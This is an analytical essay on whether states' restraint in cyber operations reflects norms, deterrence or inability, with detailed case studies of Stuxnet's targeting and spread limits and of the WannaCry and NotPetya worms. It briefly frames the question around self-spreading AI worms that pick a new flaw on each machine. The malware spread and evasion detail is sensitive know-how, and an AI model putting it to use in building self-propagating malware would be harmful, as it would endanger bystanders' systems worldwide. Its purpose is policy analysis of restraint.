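# Restraint in State Cyber Operations and Whether It Could Extend to Self-Spreading AI

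## Restraint, norms and how to tell them apart

State cyber operations are intrusions, disruptions and acts of sabotage that governments, or people working on their behalf, carry out through computers. Governments have mounted thousands of them. Many only steal information, but a few have destroyed things. In 2017, two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread out of control across the world. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. No self-spreading attack has matched them since.

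This record has several possible explanations. Governments may have learned to hold back, and perhaps now expect one another to. Some may have no working worm, and others may prefer to keep their best break-in tools for spying. These explanations look the same from outside. The difference matters more now that researchers have built AI programs that break into computers on their own and copy themselves from one to the next, because some reasons for holding back would apply to such programs and others might not.

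### What governments do through computers

Spying is the most familiar purpose of state cyber operations. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) mentions the theft of background-check files on 21.5 million current and former US government employees and contractors, for which the US intelligence chief named China as the leading suspect. Governments complain about such spying but mostly put up with it. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a guide from the European think tank Interface for those who plan cyber operations and the governments they target, treats political espionage as a practice that states grudgingly accept. The lawyers who advised on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a scholarly guide to how international law applies online, agreed that customary law does not forbid espionage as such.

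Disruption stops a service without necessarily breaking anything. Interface's examples include an operation against Iran's petrol stations and another that put messages on train station boards telling passengers to call the Supreme Leader's office. Sabotage destroys data or equipment, as when intruders at a German steel mill caused a blast furnace to shut down improperly, which damaged the plant.

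Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to a system now to be able to disrupt it later, though the same access can also be used for spying. Interface's guide includes intrusions into American energy, water and wastewater systems for which its author could see no purpose except later disruption. That confidence is slightly at odds with another passage of the guide, which says outsiders often cannot tell whether an intruder intends any disruption, since the aim can change mid-operation.

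An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. Software makers publish fixes (patches), but many users never install them, so old exploits still work. A worm is a self-copying program that spreads between computers with nobody directing each step, whereas a virus, as Finnemore and Hollis explain, needs someone to open the file or program that carries it. A wiper is malware that destroys data or makes machines unusable. In August 2012, while most staff at the oil company Saudi Aramco were away for Ramadan, a wiper named Shamoon copied files to an unknown server and then erased the machines it had infected. Employees unplugged computers to stop it, but it still reached thirty-five thousand machines, nearly three-quarters of the company's total.

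Some malware carries spread limits, which are features that confine it, such as a check that the machine is the intended target, a cap on the number of copies, an expiry date, or a kill switch that stops the program. Without them, an operator risks loss of control, meaning it can no longer direct, confine or stop a tool it released. It also risks blowback, which is harm to itself, its allies or uninvolved countries.

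An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and carries out steps with software tools, with little or no human direction. An AI worm is a worm that uses such a model to decide how to enter each new machine. According to Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026), a traditional worm relies on a single flaw, so patching that flaw stops the spread, while an AI worm can look for a different flaw each time. If it runs on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, the model's developer cannot switch it off.

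### Restraint is conduct, a norm is an expectation

Restraint means that a state does not cause harm that it could cause, whatever its reason. The definition covers a government that refrains from wiping hospital computers because it thinks this is wrong, and also one that refrains only because it fears retaliation.

A norm of restraint requires more than restraint alone. Finnemore, a political scientist, and Hollis, an international lawyer, start from the standard definition of a norm as "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." They draw four ingredients from it. A norm applies to a particular group, and it requires, permits or forbids some conduct. It has a basis for calling that conduct proper or improper, which may be law, politics, culture or professional standards. Finally, the members of the group share the expectation. Writing alone a year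 later, Finnemore stressed this last ingredient, arguing that nobody can create a norm by announcing it. That caution applies equally to the voluntary norms that a UN expert group set out in 2015 and to any think tank's list.

In September 2015, presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither the United States nor China would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. The pledge had three ingredients of a norm: a clear group (the two states), fairly specific conduct, and a basis in a public political commitment. Whether China shared the expectation was disputed within months. Finnemore and Hollis call such cases lip service, in which members profess a norm but resist changing what they do. They would not dismiss lip service, though. The Soviet Union signed the human rights commitments in the 1975 Helsinki Accords insincerely, but campaigners were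 able to use the gap between its words and its conduct.

A norm can influence people who do not believe in it. *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, a RAND Corporation study by Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues (2022), describes how a well-established norm discourages certain acts, because other governments may isolate or sanction the violator and its own public may think less of its leaders. Even a leader who rejects the norm has to consider those consequences, so obeying the norm is harder to distinguish from fearing them than it first seems. A rough test is to ask whether the leader fears that other governments will treat the country as an outlaw, which depends on a norm, or fears something like an airstrike, which need not.

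The members of a group can share a norm without agreeing on why the conduct is right. Finnemore and Hollis call this an incompletely theorized agreement, a term they borrow from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and give the example of reporting software flaws responsibly. Companies do it to protect their profits, some researchers out of a sense of duty and others for the reward money, and states for national security. So a selfish motive behind a state's restraint does not by itself rule out a norm.

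Norms can also grow out of habit. People who meet in the same conference room for a week start to regard certain chairs as Jane's or Joe's, though nobody assigned them. In the same way, restraint that began as caution could over the years become something governments believe they are owed. States know that harmful habits can become norms too. Finnemore and Hollis read the American indictment of five Chinese military officers in May 2014, on charges of hacking US companies, as an attempt to keep commercial spying from becoming accepted simply because nobody had objected. They think Washington has been reluctant to discuss its reported part in Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, because admitting it would also set a precedent.

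### Limits that rivals keep without talks

A tacit limit falls between bare restraint and a full norm. Rivals observe it without writing it down or openly agreeing to it. In the classic account, *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains how two sides can settle on a limit when they cannot or will not negotiate, a process he called tacit bargaining.

Schelling began with people who only want to coordinate. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without prior arrangement, a majority of his small, informal sample chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each was looking for the place the other would expect them to expect. Schelling called such a place a focal point. Focal points stand out because they are conspicuous and unique, not because they are fair or efficient. He then added conflict, with two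 commanders who each want as much land as possible but also want to avoid a clash, and who must each pick a line for their troops without consulting the other. More than half of his respondents drew the line along the river. Those who chose another line almost never matched anyone.

Schelling's wartime example was poison gas. Japan used it in China during the Second World War, but Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other on the battlefield, and Schelling thought the understanding behind such restraint was largely tacit. A rule permitting some gas would have left both sides to settle how much, against whom, and whether only in defence or only with warning, while "no gas" left none of this open. He concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a limit of degree gives the two sides nowhere obvious to stop. Tacit limits are also brittle,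 and once someone breaks one, the parties may not find another in time.

For malware, the argument suggests that a rule of "no self-spreading weapons" would hold better than "no worm that infects more than ten thousand machines". A rival can see whether a program copies itself but can hardly know what number the other side had in mind.

A tacit limit of this sort is not yet a norm. Schelling described the understanding not to use gas as voluntary and reciprocal, enforced only by the threat of reply in kind (the passage is reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons, but in his view it only supplied a rule that both sides could keep if they chose. On that account, each side might have thought gas acceptable and still not used it.

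Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, applied these ideas to cyber operations. They argued that open negotiation had produced little beyond agreements among countries that already agreed, and that rivals would instead learn one another's limits by acting and watching, each behaving in a recognisable pattern. They thought most operations already kept to a tacitly agreed competition below the threshold of war. The idea is plausible, but it depends heavily on rivals being able to recognise these patterns. Anyone can see an army stop at a river, but when an intruder refrains from wiping a network it has secretly entered, nobody can see that restraint unless the victim finds the intruder and works out what it could have done.

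### Four reasons for not acting

When a state has a quarrel with another and does not release a destructive worm, a norm is one possible reason. Its leaders may think releasing one is wrong, or expect others to treat it as wrong.

States may also hold back out of fear. The target might retaliate, and Mazarr and colleagues note that victims of a sufficiently destructive cyberattack reserve the right to respond with physical force. The weapon might also spread back to the state that released it. NotPetya, which its makers designed to confine its damage to Ukraine, did severe harm across the world. The Interface guide describes operators as seldom trying to meet standards of responsible behaviour in full, but as carefully weighing political consequences and the risk of retaliation.

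The state may also lack the ability. Halstead and Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, say the main obstacle is what they call elite exploits, which work against widely used software, need no action by the user and give the attacker high-level control remotely. They judge these to be much harder to make than the rest of a worm. Strictly speaking, a state that lacks them is not showing restraint. A government may also be able to build a worm that spreads but not one that stops, in which case inability and fear of blowback are much the same reason for holding back.

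Finally, states may hold back because the same tools are more useful for spying. An exploit keeps its value while the software's maker does not know about the flaw. A disruptive attack leads investigators to the flaw, the maker patches it, and the state loses the covert access that depended on it. An intelligence agency with good access to a rival's ministries has little reason to give that up for a brief disruption.

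These reasons can operate together, and one fact can fit several. Mazarr and colleagues observed that no major cyber power had launched widespread destructive hacks on another, and took this as a sign that implicit norms might gradually be emerging. They also suggested that a form of deterrence might be taking hold. Both may be true, but the absence of such attacks does not favour either explanation. Telling the reasons apart requires other evidence that we would expect to find under one but not another.

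| If the reason is | one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| a norm | Uninvolved countries call a breach wrong, and states hold back even against weak targets that could not hit back. |
| fear of retaliation or blowback | States spare strong rivals and attack weak ones; their tools carry limits that protect themselves and their friends. |
| lack of ability | Restraint ends soon after the state acquires the missing tool. |
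| a better use for the tools | The same exploits turn up in quiet spying, and destruction comes when war breaks out or a patch is about to make them worthless. |

### Five tests, and why secrecy blunts them

A state's inaction can reveal something about norms only if the state had both the means and a motive to act. Motives are often public, since quarrels between governments make the news, but governments hide their arsenals. Outsiders generally learn what a state could do when the state does it or when someone steals the tool. The exploits in WannaCry and NotPetya came from the US National Security Agency and became public because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Outsiders cannot count the comparable tools that states have built but not used, and a study of restraint would want that count.

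Researchers can more easily check whether the makers built limits into the tool, because they can capture malware and take it apart. Stuxnet infected machines around the world but did its damage only at one Iranian plant. Code is probably the best physical evidence on this subject, but it is poor evidence of motive. A program that stays dormant on the wrong machines harms fewer bystanders and also attracts less attention, so a programmer might write the same code out of scruple or only to avoid detection. Some limits are not deliberate. According to Halstead and Righetti, the kill switch that halted WannaCry after seven hours was there by accident.

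Condemnation is the test closest to the definition of a norm, provided that others call the breach wrong and not simply harmful. Protest from an uninvolved country is therefore stronger evidence than protest from the victim, who would object in any case. But before anyone can condemn a state, someone has to identify it, which takes time, skill and sometimes luck. Governments have got this badly wrong. American officials once attributed a set of intrusions, Solar Sunrise, to a state, but Finnemore and Hollis note that the culprits were three teenagers. Even when a victim is sure, its proof may be secret, and Mazarr and colleagues point out that other governments may hesitate to punish anyone on the victim's word alone. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a government that does not protest may regard the act as acceptable, be unwilling to reveal how it found out, or not know about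 the act.

An accused state's response is informative mainly when it offers an excuse. A state that pleads accident, or insists that it aimed only at a military target, concedes that there was something to excuse. A flat denial is much weaker evidence. North Korea denied hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, but it would have done so whether it thought the attack shameful, feared punishment or was innocent. Governments also deny spying, which hardly any of them considers forbidden. Denial is easy in cyber operations because planners often aim for plausible deniability, meaning credible doubt about a state's involvement.

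The remaining test is whether behaviour changed afterwards, but it can only draw on operations that someone has discovered. Fewer discoveries may mean fewer operations or better hiding. A state may also drop a method because defenders have fixed the vulnerability it relied on. This problem soon affected assessments of the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi. By early 2016 one commentator was describing a decline in Chinese commercial spying, while another reported the top US intelligence official's view that China was still successfully spying on the United States. In 2018 Fischerkeller and Harknett judged that the agreement had failed, citing evidence of sustained campaigns by China-based operatives against American companies and universities.

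## Stuxnet, a worm with limits written into its code

Stuxnet was a sabotage program aimed at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. Iran used an old model, the IR-1, which often broke even without interference. CyberScoop noted in 2025 that independent reports attribute the operation to the US and Israeli governments. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study by a specialist in industrial control systems, mentions that a New York Times reporter found perhaps five to ten senior officials eager to talk about the operation.

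The code itself is weaker evidence of who wrote it. It contains a date and a word that some people took as allusions to Jewish history, but *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, warned that attackers would naturally want to implicate someone else.

### Sabotage meant to look like bad luck

Langner describes two versions that worked differently. In 2007 someone uploaded a sample of the early version to a public virus-scanning service, where no antivirus company understood it. This version closed valves around the centrifuges to raise the gas pressure inside, while replaying 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings so that the control room saw nothing odd. It also monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before they failed all at once. Langner infers that the makers wanted rotors to wear out early and Iranian engineers to doubt their own competence.

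The version that appeared in 2009 was cruder. It pushed the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a halt and sped them up again, which can break a rotor.

Outsiders still cannot say how much Stuxnet achieved. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who estimated that up to ten percent of centrifuges broke each year in normal operation. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges could in theory produce. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years, but concedes that something else might have caused the trouble in 2009, since nobody has published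 how many controllers the worm reached.

### The limits, one at a time

Stuxnet had two kinds of limits, one on where it could copy itself and another on where it could do harm.

Stuxnet limited the harm it could do by checking its target before activating its payload, the part of the program that did the damage. Symantec found that it first looked for one model of Siemens controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery. It then counted frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, and went no further unless it found at least 33 from one or both of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and the other in Finland. Finally, it monitored the motors to confirm that they ran between 807 and 1,210 hertz, which took about thirteen days if they behaved as its makers expected. Water systems and gas pipelines also use frequency converters, so a less selective program might have wrecked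 pumps in a town with Siemens equipment.

Such a check does not remove the worm from the wrong computer, so the owner still has to find and delete it. The check can also stop the worm from attacking its intended target if that target changes. Langner points out that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades (the linked groups in which they run), and that such changes would have made the early pressure attack useless.

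Stuxnet travelled on USB sticks because engineers at plants like Natanz use them to carry files to isolated computers. It deleted itself from a stick once that stick had infected three computers, and an infected computer stopped copying it onto sticks after 21 days. Both rules presumably kept a single stick from infecting office after office until somebody noticed.

But the cap applied to each stick separately, so it slowed the spread without limiting the total number of infections. If every newly infected computer passed the program to one fresh stick, and every stick infected three computers, the tenth round alone would add 59,049 machines. Each copy already carried a record of the computers it had passed through, so the makers could also have limited the length of the chain, but Symantec describes no such rule.

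Stuxnet's stop date was 24 June 2012. The worm checked the computer's clock before installing itself and before copying itself to a USB stick, and after that date it did neither. An expiry date is valuable because it needs no contact with the operator, and because worms otherwise keep circulating for years among unpatched computers, but it depends on the clock being right. Stuxnet's date also came late, two years after the worm was discovered, and did not undo existing infections. Langner found no logic in the program that could switch off the malicious code in a controller it had already infected.

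Stuxnet's makers could also send new code to infected computers through two servers that the computers contacted over the internet. This channel could not directly reach the isolated machines that mattered most, and it stopped working in Iran in August 2010, when the national telecommunications provider blocked the traffic. Any kill switch that requires malware to reach a server can fail for the same reasons.

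### How it got out

The early version hardly spread. According to Langner, somebody had to install it directly or pass on an infected configuration file, and it could infect only computers with Siemens engineering software. The 2009 version copied itself across local networks and by USB stick, which he takes as a sign that the makers had lost their direct route into the plant. Drawing on press investigations, Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021) report in *Limiting Viral Spread* that a mole took the first version into Natanz on a USB stick, and that the makers later infected five outside contractors who did not know what they were carrying. Consistent with this, Symantec traced the infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which the makers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010.

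Even the later version spread only between computers that shared a network or a USB stick, and it never searched the internet at random for victims. But contractors at Natanz also plugged their laptops in at other customers' sites. Some of those customers had further contractors, and some used remote connections that join distant offices into one network, so a program confined to "local" networks could cross continents. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer's laptop caught it from a controller at Natanz and then went online. He points out that an infected controller held only the payload, without the part that spreads.

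By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. Roughly 60,000 were in Iran and 40,000 elsewhere. The count leaves out an unknown number of infected computers that never contacted the servers Symantec was monitoring. Using samples it had recovered, the company traced 12,000 infections to ten starting points. The March 2010 version of the worm accounted for 69 percent of them. It was the first version to exploit a flaw that ran the worm as soon as a user viewed the contents of a USB stick. An almost identical April version spread much less, perhaps because it started in a better-protected department, though Symantec cautions that it had recovered only a small share of the samples.

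Stuxnet did little damage outside Natanz. The oil company Chevron had the worm on its systems and suffered no harm, and Kaminska and colleagues conclude that the payload acted only at the plant. The number of infections was also small for the time, and a commentary in SecurityWeek called it tiny compared with that of ordinary worms such as Conficker.

Stuxnet's limit on effects worked, but its limit on spread did not. I think this is because the two limits need different information.

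A worm can check the equipment at hand to determine whether to do harm. But inspecting the current machine can't show how far the worm will spread, because that depends on which laptops people later plug into which networks.

The payload check also could not stop others from copying the ideas in the code. Langner lists techniques that Stuxnet made available to copycats, such as feeding a controller false sensor data and disabling its normal program with a single instruction. The makers of the spyware Gauss hid its payload by encrypting it with a key derived from values found only on the target machine, but a handful of private researchers worked out what Stuxnet's payload did.

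### What a discriminating worm requires

Kaminska and colleagues start from a view that scholars had already defended, that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. For a weapon to discriminate, its makers must design it so that they can direct it at a chosen target and avoid serious harm to everyone else.

Both conditions required exact knowledge in advance. The mole visited Natanz several times to record how its systems were set up, and the attackers revised the code several times before launching it. Langner argues that they must also have tested it on a working replica of a cascade, using real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers worked on it for six months, not counting testers and managers.

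An attacker must also know which other systems depend on the target. A foreign ministry's mail server might also carry the health ministry's mail. Damaging a system can do more harm to connected computers than destroying it, since they may cope with a lost connection but keep using corrupted data. The copying itself must not cause trouble, as it did in 1988, when the Morris worm overloaded the machines it reached.

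Natanz was a fairly easy case on all these counts because it was an isolated plant with an unusual arrangement of equipment. Langner notes that power stations and chemical plants mostly run standard products from a few suppliers. A check as specific as Stuxnet's would have far fewer differences to use in telling one country's power station from another's.

The security company ESET argued, in a paper on using malware for attack and active defence, that the effects of releasing such code are hard to predict and that operators can easily lose control of it. Stuxnet's spread supports this argument, though the damage it caused does not. But its operators had a mole and a replica of the target, which few operations will have.

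### Care or concealment

Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said Stuxnet felt as though it had been "written by or governed by a team of Washington lawyers". He was giving his impression of the code, not an account of how it was written. Kaminska and colleagues largely agree with him. They contrast Stuxnet with NotPetya, which released its payload on any machine it could, and conclude that Stuxnet's makers fully intended to spare bystanders. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to.

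Secrecy would also explain much of the code that limited Stuxnet, since its makers needed many months of undisturbed sabotage. Some of the worm's other checks are hard to explain except as concealment. For example, it used one of its network exploits only where the antivirus definitions dated from before January 2009, which did not protect bystanders.

Limits in code do not imply that lawyers were involved, either. Malware has often included such limits since at least the Morris worm. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveyed programs going back to 1982 for measures that future weapons might borrow.

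There is also an engineering explanation for these limits. Stuxnet sent different commands to the Finnish and Iranian converters, so it had to identify the equipment before it could do anything useful. This explains why it checked the make of the converters, but less obviously why it required at least 33 of them.

Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers came to worry less about discovery. The later version used several previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which made it conspicuous to antivirus researchers, and it suspended a controller's normal program for up to an hour. If the payload check had served only secrecy, one might expect the makers to have dropped it then. They simplified the trigger but still excluded practically every plant except Natanz, which is modest evidence that they kept the check out of care or for engineering reasons.

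The case that Stuxnet's makers took care to limit its spread is weaker. Infected computers sent the makers their names, their addresses and whether they had the Siemens software, so the makers could see the worm spreading beyond its target. Kaminska and colleagues think the wider spread was very probably unintentional. Langner thinks the makers anticipated and accepted it, partly because it could reveal the contractors' other clients and perhaps undeclared nuclear sites. His account better explains why the attackers left Stuxnet on the wrong machines when, as Kaminska and colleagues report, they could most likely have deleted it. Deleting it would have helped bystanders and reduced the risk of discovery, so leaving it suggests that neither care nor secrecy was the overriding motive.

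Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether the limits reflected care or concealment. A legal review that rejected a version because it endangered others would show care, while a planning paper that set the USB cap at three to delay detection would show concealment. Without such documents, the best evidence is what the makers did once secrecy had lost most of its value. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. The makers kept their servers for some time after that, and the program contained an uninstall routine. Yet Symantec, which began monitoring the traffic in July, detected no further code from them, and according to its timeline, outside researchers identified the Windows flaws that Microsoft then had to fix. The makers may have given a private warning that went unrecorded. Silence also protected their identity, so they may have cared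 about the owners of those 40,000 computers but cared more about not getting caught.

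## The worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya

Stuxnet's makers studied one plant and wrote a worm to fit it. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya instead started with a break-in tool that someone else had written and that worked on hundreds of millions of ordinary Windows computers.

### The leak

The tool was EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had by 2012 at the latest. According to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing code to use it. The flaw was in an old Windows system for sharing files over a network, and it let an attacker run programs on a distant machine with the highest privileges Windows grants, without a password or anyone clicking on anything. About 400 million computers had the flaw. The NSA kept it secret for at least five years and used it for surveillance and counterterrorism.

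In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced that they had stolen "cyber weapons" from a hacking unit linked to the NSA, and offered them for auction. According to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017 after a warning from the NSA, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, WannaCry struck on 12 May, and NotPetya struck on 27 June. Many owners had still not installed the patch when the attacks came. Others had no patch to install in March. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary note in *NotPetya* (2021), a Columbia University case study, that Microsoft patched older versions of Windows only after the leak and never patched the oldest.

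Both attackers had started work before the leak. On 9 February 2017 researchers found a test version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading, so it looks like a harmful program built before its makers had a way to spread it. Sandworm, a hacking group inside Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's exploits by February, two months before the public did. Halstead and Righetti leave open whether the two governments lacked exploits that good or had some and were saving them for spying.

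Having the stolen NSA tools did not determine what people did with them. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak. It used seven of the tools, while WannaCry used two, but it carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after journalists noticed it. Conscience or fear of the police could explain the shutdown equally well.

### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Each infected machine searched its local network and random internet addresses for other computers with the flaw, broke into them with EternalBlue and installed a copy, which then did the same. The worm did not select victims by country or type. Infections doubled about every 1.2 hours and reached roughly 230,000 in the first seven hours. At a White House briefing that December, Tom Bossert, President Trump's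 homeland security adviser, said the victims included hospitals, schools, businesses and homes in more than 150 countries, and that the damage to British hospitals had put lives at risk.

Before encrypting anything, each copy of WannaCry tried to reach a web address made of gibberish, and if it got a response from a live page, it left the files alone. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed the address, found that nobody owned it and registered it for a small fee. New encryption then largely stopped, but copies behind a firewall that blocked the address got no response and carried on. Some network operators may have blacklisted the address as malicious, which would have put their own users back in danger.

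Halstead and Righetti call this kill switch accidental, but they concede in a footnote that nobody knows why it was there, and that North Korea's programmers may have wanted some control over the spread. If so, they built the control badly, because they had not registered the address themselves. Anyone who read the code could register it and trigger the kill switch, so the programmers could not control when that happened.

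WannaCry earned very little. Its payment addresses received about $250,000, and it is unclear whether North Korea ever cashed any of it. The programmers had no way to match a payment to a particular computer, so paying did not reliably bring the files back, and people stopped paying once this became known. North Korean hackers had stolen far more in a targeted theft, taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

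Observers disagree about WannaCry's purpose. Halstead and Righetti treat it as an attempt to raise money for a heavily sanctioned state. Bossert told reporters it was "meant to cause havoc and destruction" and that the money was a side benefit, reasoning that a competent ransomware author would have unlocked the computers of those who paid. A reporter at the same briefing objected that chaos was not North Korea's usual style. Hutchins suggests that the worm got out before its makers had finished it.

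Early release explains the broken payment system as well as Bossert's theory of a plan to cause havoc does, and it also explains the many other coding errors, which his theory does not. The main evidence against early release is secret. The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack* reports that Bossert said the US had intelligence pointing to a command from Kim to release the malware. Such an order is hard to reconcile with an accidental release, but a leader can order the release of malware his programmers have not finished. The public evidence fits unfinished ransomware better.

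Whichever account is right, WannaCry shows hardly any restraint. If North Korea wanted ransoms, spreading the worm widely helped, because more victims meant more payers. Its planners must have foreseen serious harm to strangers. They also risked harming China, a friendly country that accounts for most of North Korea's trade. Bossert said that people there "took this one badly". North Korea itself has few computers facing the internet, so a worm that spreads back there does less damage than it would almost anywhere else.

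Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, and the United States did so in December. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan joined in denouncing North Korea. Bossert said investigators based the finding on technical links to tools, habits and infrastructure they had already traced to North Korea, but that he could not share all of the evidence.

### NotPetya

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80 percent of Ukrainian companies and one of only two that the authorities approved for firms working with the government. Steinberg and colleagues describe how the attackers stole an employee's password at the small firm that made M.E.Doc, exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years, and hid a back door in the program's updates. Customers installed the malware with these updates, and it lay dormant from 22 June until 27 June, the eve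 of Ukraine's Constitution Day.

Once active, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit to infect machines that lacked Microsoft's patch. It also used Mimikatz, a freely available tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected machine, NotPetya could use that person's credentials to infect every other machine the administrator could access, patched or not. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the open internet for targets. It spread only within networks, including across the private links between a company's offices in different countries.

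NotPetya then encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start and showed a ransom note. It was a wiper disguised as ransomware, since no key existed that could have restored the data.

In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, power, airports and the metro. A Ukrainian official claimed that a tenth of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and that half of those were beyond repair. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts three-quarters of the reported infections in Ukraine and the rest in at least 64 other countries.

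The case of the shipping company Maersk shows how NotPetya spread abroad, where a quarter of the infections occurred. Maersk's office in Odessa had M.E.Doc because it had to file Ukrainian tax returns. On 26 June an administrator logged in to the infected server, which exposed their credentials. The next day NotPetya spread across Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes and disabled it within about an hour. Seventeen of the company's 76 port terminals had trouble with cranes and gates, and staff took bookings over WhatsApp and Gmail. The servers that controlled access to the network all went down together, except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. An employee carried its data to Nigeria for a colleague to fly to Britain. Maersk's technical staff had planned to divide the network into compartments, which would have contained the damage, but the plan never went ahead because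 it did not count towards the bonuses of the executives in charge.

Merck, the American drug company, lost $870 million according to Steinberg and colleagues, or up to $670 million according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp. The attack also interrupted its vaccine production. FedEx reported $400 million in costs through its European subsidiary. NotPetya also infected two of Russia's largest state-owned companies, the oil producer Rosneft and the gas company Gazprom.

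### How far was it meant to go?

Halstead and Righetti distinguish the harm an attacker intends, the harm it foresees as a side effect, and the harm it does not foresee. They classify NotPetya's damage to Ukraine as intended and its damage to Russian companies as unforeseen. The damage to hundreds of firms in other countries falls between the two and is harder to classify.

Some analysts think Sandworm meant NotPetya's damage to stay in Ukraine. The worm got in through a program little used elsewhere and spread only within connected networks, although its makers had an exploit that could have carried it across the internet, as WannaCry had shown six weeks earlier. Making NotPetya spread that way would have taken only a small change, so the omission looks deliberate.

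Steinberg and colleagues argue instead that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, and used their connected supply chains to do it. The choice of tax software fits this view, since every foreign firm with an office in Ukraine has to file taxes there. But the view makes it hard to explain why NotPetya also hit Rosneft and Gazprom, which are Russian. Russia could also have punished foreign companies by wrecking only their Ukrainian offices, without wiping computers in Copenhagen.

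In *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the UK Foreign Office named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets and blamed the wider spread on the malware's "indiscriminate design".

The code supports a version of the British view. NotPetya was limited in where it could copy itself, but it had no check comparable to Stuxnet's to limit where it did harm. Checking each computer's language or time zone before wiping the disk would have spared most of Maersk, though not its office in Odessa. Without such a check, only the way other people's networks were connected could keep NotPetya inside Ukraine. Sandworm's programmers almost certainly knew that Stuxnet had already reached companies around the world through contractors and remote connections. Britain's cyber security centre also found signs of a high level of planning and research, according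 to its statement, which WiredGov reprinted as *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*.

The NotPetya attackers very probably foresaw damage to foreign firms' offices in Ukraine, and they should have foreseen that it would spread further. They may not have expected it to spread so far, or to hit Russia.

### What the worms cost

The usual figure for NotPetya is the White House's $10 billion. It goes back to Bossert, and nobody has published the calculation behind it.

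The only academic estimate that Halstead and Righetti found is close to that figure. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) found that eight companies outside Ukraine that NotPetya had hit directly reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. They then compared 233 customers of those companies with similar firms in the same country, industry and size class that had no such link. The customers' profits fell by about $7.3 billion in all relative to the other firms. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, four-fifths of which is estimated from the comparison rather than taken from reported losses.

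The estimate counts as losses some sales that went to victims' rivals and some that were only delayed, which inflates it. One German company, for example, moved €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next. But the study also leaves out all governments and every company in Ukraine, where most of the infections were, which lowers the estimate. Halstead and Righetti's rough correction for these omissions gives $17 billion.

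They also made a second estimate, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack cost the country half a percent of its GDP. They divided this by the estimated number of Ukrainian infections, raised the cost per machine in line with average income in each affected country, and got only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less, partly because the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such sums "rather arbitrary". Both estimates measure losses in money, but losing a dollar hurts more in Ukraine than in Denmark, since income per person in Ukraine is perhaps a fifteenth of that in the richer affected countries.

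WannaCry's total cost is even less certain, because no one has studied it systematically. Halstead and Righetti set an upper limit of about $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less damage to each machine. They reach their estimate of about $1 billion by taking a published estimate that English hospitals lost £6 million and scaling it up to the whole health service, then to the world. They say they have little confidence in the result. A simpler calculation in a footnote, which assumes that the health service's losses were proportional to the world economy's, gives between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on which British estimate they start from.

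Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry had a kill switch, NotPetya did not spread over the open internet, and both used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Halstead and Righetti used four methods to estimate what worst-case versions would have cost in 2017.

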